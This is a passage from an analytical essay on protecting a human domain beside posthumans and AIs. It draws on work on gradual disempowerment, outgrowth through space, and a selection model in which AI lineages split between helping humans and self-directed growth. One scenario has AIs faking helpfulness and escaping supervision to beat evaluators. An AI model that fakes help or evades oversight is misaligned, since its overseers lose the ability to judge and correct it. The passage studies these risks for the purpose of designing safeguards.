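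How much posthumans must care about the domain for it to survive depends partly on which of them have to care. If posthumans holding 5% of the wealth wanted it to survive, they could pay for its entire 0.01% share with 0.2% of what they owned. The indifferent 95% would lose nothing and have no reason to object. But this works only if an enforcer protects the domain. Otherwise, one strong posthuman who wanted the land could take it from both the residents and those who paid for it.

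Posthumans would also have to care about humans in the right way. Someone fond of humans might keep a few thousand of them in a beautiful park, or improve them all for their own good, as many supporters of allotment thought they were doing for Native Americans. Hume's "gentle usage" would permit either. Keeping a promise to leave people their land and self-rule takes more restraint than affection normally provides, and posthumans may be confident that they know better.

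### How the reasons change as the gap widens

As the gap between baseline humans and posthumans grows, the first reason posthumans lose for keeping their promise is fear of resistance. Trade usually becomes a weaker reason too, unless posthumans happen to remain short of something that humans do not use.

The arguments from shared law and from precedent depend on the gap in power between a posthuman and her strongest peers, not on how strong humans are, because a posthuman who fears being next is afraid of other posthumans. If that gap stays small, she may keep needing the law however far she has surpassed humans. If one posthuman becomes able to defeat all the others together, he needs neither the law nor a good precedent, and he probably has no use for human labour. These reasons for keeping the promise would then all fail at once, so having several of them protects humans much less than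 it would if they were independent.

Posthumans' care for humans does not depend on anyone's strength. As posthumans grow richer, weaker care is enough to protect the human domain, because the domain becomes a smaller fraction of what they have. But care can fade as memories of human parents become distant, and a mind that can edit its own motives might remove an attachment that had become inconvenient. The benevolence of a single supreme power would protect humans only if it survived every such revision.

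Unenhanced humans could gather some evidence of whether posthumans would keep their promises before losing the ability to respond. Early digital minds would become obsolete within a few years, and their successors would have to decide whether to keep honouring the older minds' savings and contracts. If the newer minds kept paying older ones that could neither work nor fight, humans would have a reason to trust the shared law. If the newer minds passed a statute to cancel those debts, humans could expect the same treatment later.

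## Testing for slow displacement without a broken promise

Baseline humans could lose their place in the world just because everyone else grew faster, even if newer minds met every obligation and posthumans took none of the protected domain.

Bostrom described the underlying worry in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), where he considered unsteered competition among minds that can copy and redesign themselves. Such competition favours whatever reproduces best, which might not be anything people value. In one of his scenarios, minds hand over more and more of their thinking to specialised programs because that is efficient, until nobody in a busy economy is conscious. In another, those who spend time on art, play or love fall behind those who spend it all on growth.

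Small differences in growth are enough to cause slow displacement. Suppose two communities start out equal, but one grows by 2% a year while the other spends a tenth of its surplus on festivals and grows by 1.8%. After 1,000 years the first is about seven times as large as the second, and after 5,000 years about 18,000 times as large, although nobody has taken anything from the second. Baseline humans would probably give up much more than a tenth of their growth by refusing the upgrades that everyone else accepts.

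Bostrom argued that under some conditions the only remedy is a globally coordinated policy that changes which ways of life are rewarded, for instance through taxes and subsidies. An enforcer that only prevented theft and invasion would not affect the race to grow. Bostrom and Shulman also argue for intervention on political grounds, since unregulated competition would let whatever reproduces best in the very short run override the values of existing governments and voters.

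### Outgrowth through space

Most of the solar system's resources lie beyond Earth. Bostrom and Shulman point out that a society with access to these resources could quickly dwarf societies without it and eventually leave them powerless in a conflict. They think a race to grow may be more likely than an early attack, which would bring heavy losses. But once one side dominates, coercion may take few resources and therefore be more attractive.

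Suppose the domain and a posthuman society start with equal strength. The domain's strength grows by 1% a year, while that of the posthumans, who are mining the asteroids, grows by 10%. If each side's chance of winning a war equals its share of their combined strength, the domain's chance falls from 50% to about 48% in the first year. By Powell's test, a drop that small would cause a war only if fighting destroyed almost nothing. The residents therefore have no good reason to resist in any single year, but they eventually become too weak to resist at all. The posthumans are 71 times as strong as the domain after 50 years, and about 5,000 times as strong after a century.

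A guaranteed percentage of all resources, such as the proposed 0.01%, would protect the residents' income because it would grow with the total, but it would not preserve their relative strength. Bostrom and Shulman want states to supplement the Outer Space Treaty, the 1967 agreement that bars nations from claiming territory in space, to reduce the risk of conflict over resources there. Baseline humans should want their own protections written into any such supplement before posthumans expand, while their consent still matters.

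### When helping humans pays

If competition decides who prospers, humans would be safest when helping them gives a competitive advantage. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) work out when helping humans would give AI systems that advantage. They model competing *lineages*, which are families of AI systems that share a training recipe and much of their infrastructure. The model does not include posthumans, so its results apply to them only by analogy.

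Each cycle of training and deployment lasts roughly three months to a year. In each cycle, every copy of an AI is either *aligned* or *self-directed*. An aligned copy spends a fraction *c* of its resources on a service to humans, and a self-directed copy spends everything on making more copies. Each lineage passes on its share of aligned copies, *f*, to the next cycle. "Aligned" describes only what a copy does, not what it wants.

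In a normal cycle, self-directed copies multiply faster than aligned ones. But each cycle has a probability *p* of a failure that hits the whole lineage at once, such as a flaw in its shared software. After such a failure, the number of copies in the next cycle depends on restoration. Humans restore an aligned copy with probability *s* and a self-directed one with probability 1 − *s*, so *s* measures how accurately they reward help. A lineage may also be able to restore itself, and *k* is its capacity to do so divided by humans' capacity to restore it.

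Growth compounds, so one near-total loss can wipe out the gains of many good cycles. A lineage can therefore do best in the long run if some of its copies help humans, as a kind of insurance. When humans offer restoration but no other reward, the share of aligned copies that maximises long-run growth is

*f* = *p*/*c* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*)/(2*s* − 1) − (1 − *p*)*k*/(2*s* − 1),

with anything below 0 counting as 0 and anything above 1 as 1. The term *p*/*c* is the value of the insurance, which rises when failures are common and falls when helping is expensive. From this the formula subtracts the restoration that unhelpful copies get through human error and the restoration that a lineage can provide for itself.

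Lo and Zhao use the example of failures in 2% of cycles and a helping cost of 10%. The formula then gives these shares:

| Accuracy of human targeting (*s*) | Self-restoration relative to human (*k*) | Share of copies that help (*f*) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 20% |
| 95% | 0 | 15% |
| 90% | 0 | 8% |
| 85% | 0 | 0 |
| 95% | 0.1 | 4% |
| 100% | 0.2 | 0.4% |

Selection favours some help only if humans target more accurately than

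*s*(min) = [(1 − *p*)*c*(1 + *k*) + *p*] ÷ [(1 − *p*)*c* + 2*p*],

which is about 85.5% in the example if AIs cannot restore themselves at all. Equivalently, self-restoration has to stay below

*k*(max) = (2*s* − 1)*p* ÷ [(1 − *p*)*c*] − (1 − *s*).

With perfect targeting, this threshold is about 0.20. So even if humans never made a mistake, lineages would stop helping them once they could restore themselves about a fifth as well as humans could restore them.

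The incentive is much stronger if humans also reward help in normal cycles. Every copy then helps if the reward, as a fraction of a copy's normal yield, is at least *c*/(2*s* − 1). If accuracy is 95% and helping takes 10% of that yield, a reward of about 11% is enough. This is the model's most encouraging result because it doesn't depend on how often disasters happen.

### How the incentive disappears

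If total human help is fixed, each AI's share shrinks as AI numbers grow. The ratio *k* then rises even though no AI has become more capable. In the example with perfect targeting, an AI population starting at *k* = 0.02 would reach the limit after growing about tenfold. Lo and Zhao show that if AIs can keep growing without any human help, AI numbers eventually stay above the limit, and selection never favours helping again.

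A lineage could also devote resources to its own recovery. Once this gives more protection than devoting the same amount to helping humans, selection favors only recovery.

Human behaviour is a further weakness, because checking which AIs have helped takes effort, and people who never check may enjoy the results too. If everyone benefits equally, people who check do worse than those who don't, and selection eliminates the checkers. Checkers can survive if they keep enough of the benefit for themselves and enough people already check. In the example, if checkers always chose correctly which AIs to restore and everyone else chose at random, more than 71% of people would have to check before AIs had any reason to help.

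A settlement should not leave such checking to volunteers, because residents could gain by leaving the work to others. The domain could instead pay inspectors from a common fund or choose residents by lot, as courts choose jurors.

Even if AIs go on helping, they may not help enough. Lo and Zhao assume that aligned activity raises human population growth by an amount *b* and self-directed activity lowers it by an amount *d*, and that both effects increase as AIs outnumber humans. If the effects can increase without limit, humans need

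*f* > *d* ÷ (*b* + *d*).

If help and harm are equally strong, half of all AI activity has to be helpful, but the example supports at most 20%. So aligned activity would have to do humans more than four times as much good as self-directed activity did harm. If *f* is too low and AIs can outgrow humans without their help, the human population falls to zero. If AIs cannot restore themselves at all, they weaken as humans decline, which keeps the human population above zero.

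Luck can also matter. In one version of the model, human capacity to restore AIs depends on the size of the human population. Lo and Zhao ran it 1,000 times from the same starting point, varying only the failures. In 52% of the runs, AI behaviour became helpful enough for lasting human growth within ten human generations. In one of those runs, five early failures held AI numbers back while the human population grew. A run that ended badly for humans had only one early failure.

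### What drives the result

Several assumptions do most of the work in the model:

- *Failures are shared.* They hit every copy in a lineage, and the number of copies that come through depends on restoration. If failures were very rare, AIs would have little reason to insure against them.
- *Helping slows growth.* If a service to humans also made a lineage grow faster, selection would favour it without any restoration.
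- *Self-directed activity harms humans.* Lo and Zhao assume this instead of deriving it from a model of production or land use, and no law or enforcer limits the harm.
- *Copies act independently.* If all the copies in a lineage always did the same thing, selection would nearly always favour either full alignment or none.
- *AIs adapt at once.* Most of the results assume this, but in three simulated cases the median time to come close to the favoured behaviour was between 12 and 45 human generations.
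- *Nobody plans ahead.* AIs do not anticipate selection or try to influence the people who judge them.

The parameters are also largely guesswork. When Lo and Zhao drew 400,000 combinations from ranges they considered illustrative, selection favoured enough alignment for human survival in only 2.4% of them. Relaxing four of the ranges together raised this to 99.7%, so the result depends heavily on the ranges chosen. Lo and Zhao warn against reading either figure as a probability.

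Posthumans fit the model less well than AIs do. If they lived for thousands of years, selection would act over few generations, and they could foresee the danger and agree to avoid it. Digital minds that copied themselves every month would fit the model better.

The residents of the domain also differ from the humans in the model in that they would probably have no useful help to offer after a failure. They could not reward kindness themselves, but the enforcer might do so for them. For example, it could give repairs and extra computing hardware first to communities that have treated the domain well.

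An enforcer would have to be careful with punishment, however. Lo and Zhao consider a case in which evaluators misjudge 10% of AIs, and in which helping reduces an AI's growth by 10%, faking help by 15%, and escaping supervision by 20%. If the penalty for appearing unhelpful is below about 12% of an AI's new copies, openly selfish AIs do best. Above about 56%, fakers do best, because helpful AIs are sometimes penalised by mistake and fakers never are. An enforcer that ruinously punished every suspected offence might therefore help minds that are good at looking harmless to spread.

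### When institutions stop needing people

People can lose influence slowly even without competition between lineages. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well partly because these systems cannot function without people. People also steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy. But the systems' need for human work and thought may do more to keep them serving people, and it is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it.

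Firms pay people because they need workers, and they produce what people want because workers have money to spend. Labour has received about 60% of US output for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70% of output. If AI did the work more cheaply, a firm that kept its human staff would lose business to one that didn't. Workers would no longer receive most of the money, and firms would gradually shift to producing for whoever did.

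Culture has depended on people in a similar way, because an idea needed human followers to spread it. An idea that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. If AIs wrote, selected and passed on most ideas, an idea could spread while doing people much more harm.

States have needed citizens to pay taxes, work in government and fight. Officials and soldiers can refuse orders, and an angry population can rebel. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by taxes on AI companies to *rentier states*, which get most of their income from sources such as oil and tend to be less answerable to their citizens. A state with an automated army would also no longer need soldiers' consent.

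Slow displacement doesn't require a plot or a lawless AI. It could begin with *relative disempowerment*, in which people grow richer while their share of wealth and influence shrinks. In *absolute disempowerment*, they struggle to meet basic needs because AIs have outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Kulveit and colleagues warn that rapid economic growth could hide the shift as it happens.

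They also argue that repairing one system can put more strain on another. If the state taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people could buy food again, but they would depend on a state that no longer depended on them. Moravec's pension would leave people dependent in the same way.

### Replies to the argument

People would probably notice some of this, especially if they had AI advisers that were loyal to them. An honest adviser could warn a worker that a new law would reduce her influence and help her organise against it. This is a strong argument against the idea that humans would drift into powerlessness without realising it. It is a weaker answer to the problem of competition, because a firm or country that understands the danger may still lose by holding back alone. Loyal advisers would help most if they could also arrange agreements that everyone kept.

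Another reply is that people without useful work already live securely, so usefulness is evidently not the only source of protection. Pensioners and heirs live on property or public promises, and citizens of some oil states are comfortable despite having little say in government. But pensioners have working relatives and votes, and oil states still need some cooperation from their people. These examples show that people can stay comfortable for a while after they stop being useful, in societies that other humans run.

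*Gradual Disempowerment* also depends on AI becoming able to replace people in nearly everything that matters. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, identifies uninterrupted progress in AI as an assumption they share. If progress stalled while some essential work still needed humans, people would keep a good deal of leverage. This possibility offers little reassurance in a settlement with posthumans, who by definition already far exceed ordinary human ability.

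Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that delegation alone is not permanent disempowerment, because people may keep effective rights to decide, other ways of doing the work, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. Their loss of influence becomes permanent only when there is no realistic way to restore it. This seems the most useful reply for a designer, since it suggests a test. Residents who hand a task to an outside system should periodically show that they can take it back.

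### Whether a self-sufficient domain escapes

A protected domain could avoid much of this if its residents needed no outside income or influence. If residents grow their own food and work for one another, cheap posthuman labour does not end their wages. Their local government depends on their taxes and cooperation, so it still has reason to listen to them. Their culture still depends on human followers, provided the border keeps out tailored persuasion.

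Residents of such a domain accept relative disempowerment from the start, giving up most influence over the wider world in exchange for control of their home. A falling share of world output would therefore not by itself mean that the settlement had failed. Kulveit and colleagues observe that many Indigenous cultures in North America are in some ways more vibrant than ever while having little influence in the states around them.

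The same argument applies to the enforcer, which draws its power from the posthuman economy or from machines and would lose nothing if the residents stopped cooperating. Its relationship to them resembles that of a rentier state to its citizens, however well they govern their own towns. Self-sufficiency therefore resolves the worry about income but not the one about protection. The domain still needs an enforcer whose loyalty doesn't depend on what residents can give it.

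Self-sufficiency might not last, either. An appendix to Lo and Zhao models people who can either maintain abilities that work without AI or rely on AI. Independence reduces the number of children people have by a fraction *c*(H), but when AI systems fail, only independent people have any children. If failures strike a fraction *p*(H) of human generations, selection favours an independent share of

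*p*(H) ÷ *c*(H),

up to a maximum of 1. Suppose independence costs 30%. If failures strike one generation in ten, about a third of people remain independent, but if they strike one in a hundred, only about 3% do. Real people wouldn't wait for selection to change their habits, and few failures would be so severe. Still, the more reliable the outside systems became, the less reason each resident would have to keep a hand pump or learn to set a bone.

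### Warning signs

Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking the fraction of major corporate decisions that AIs make, and tracking AI's share of national output separately from the shares of labour and capital. Residents would need measures that relate more directly to their own lives, and each of these can be misleading.

| Sign | What to measure | What should worry residents | How it can mislead |
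|---|---|---|---|
| Land | Usable land and water per resident | The amount falls, or residents could not afford to replace what they lost | The area can stay the same while the soil or water gets worse |
| Energy | Energy per resident, and the domain's share of the total | Energy per resident falls, or the share falls so far that coercion would be cheap | The share can fall while residents prosper |
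| Legal cases | Cases filed, won and carried out | Residents win less often, or stop filing | The rate of wins can hold steady if residents bring only their strongest cases |
| Departures | Share of each birth year that leaves before thirty | The share rises from one birth year to the next | A low rate can mean that leaving is too hard |
| Dependence | Essential services that still work without outside systems | Fewer services work in each test | People can prepare for a test they know is coming |

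Energy needs to be measured in two ways. The amount per resident shows whether people can live as they choose, while the share of the total gives a rough idea of how easily outsiders could overpower them. If a domain's energy stayed constant while the whole society's grew by 10% a year, the domain would lose more than 99% of its share within 50 years.

To test for dependence, the domain could disconnect from outside systems for a week each year, starting on a date that inspectors choose by lot and announce only that morning. Hospitals could keep an emergency link. The exercise would also give residents a reason to maintain skills they would otherwise let lapse.

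Slow trends are hard to see when there are few cases. Suppose residents bring 40 cases a year and usually win half of them, and their chance of winning then falls by one percentage point a year. The yearly results would vary by about eight points by chance alone. Residents would need about 15 years of records before the decline stood out clearly, and by then they would be winning only about 35% of their cases.

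Residents could shorten the wait by having the enforcer rule each year on several hundred test cases with known correct answers, mixed with real ones so that it could not tell them apart. They should also agree in advance on what happens when a measure crosses its limit. If the domain failed two disconnection tests in a row, for example, it might stop admitting new outside systems until it passed one. Without such a rule, residents would have to argue over every bad result while they still relied on the systems in question, and they might well decide to wait another year.
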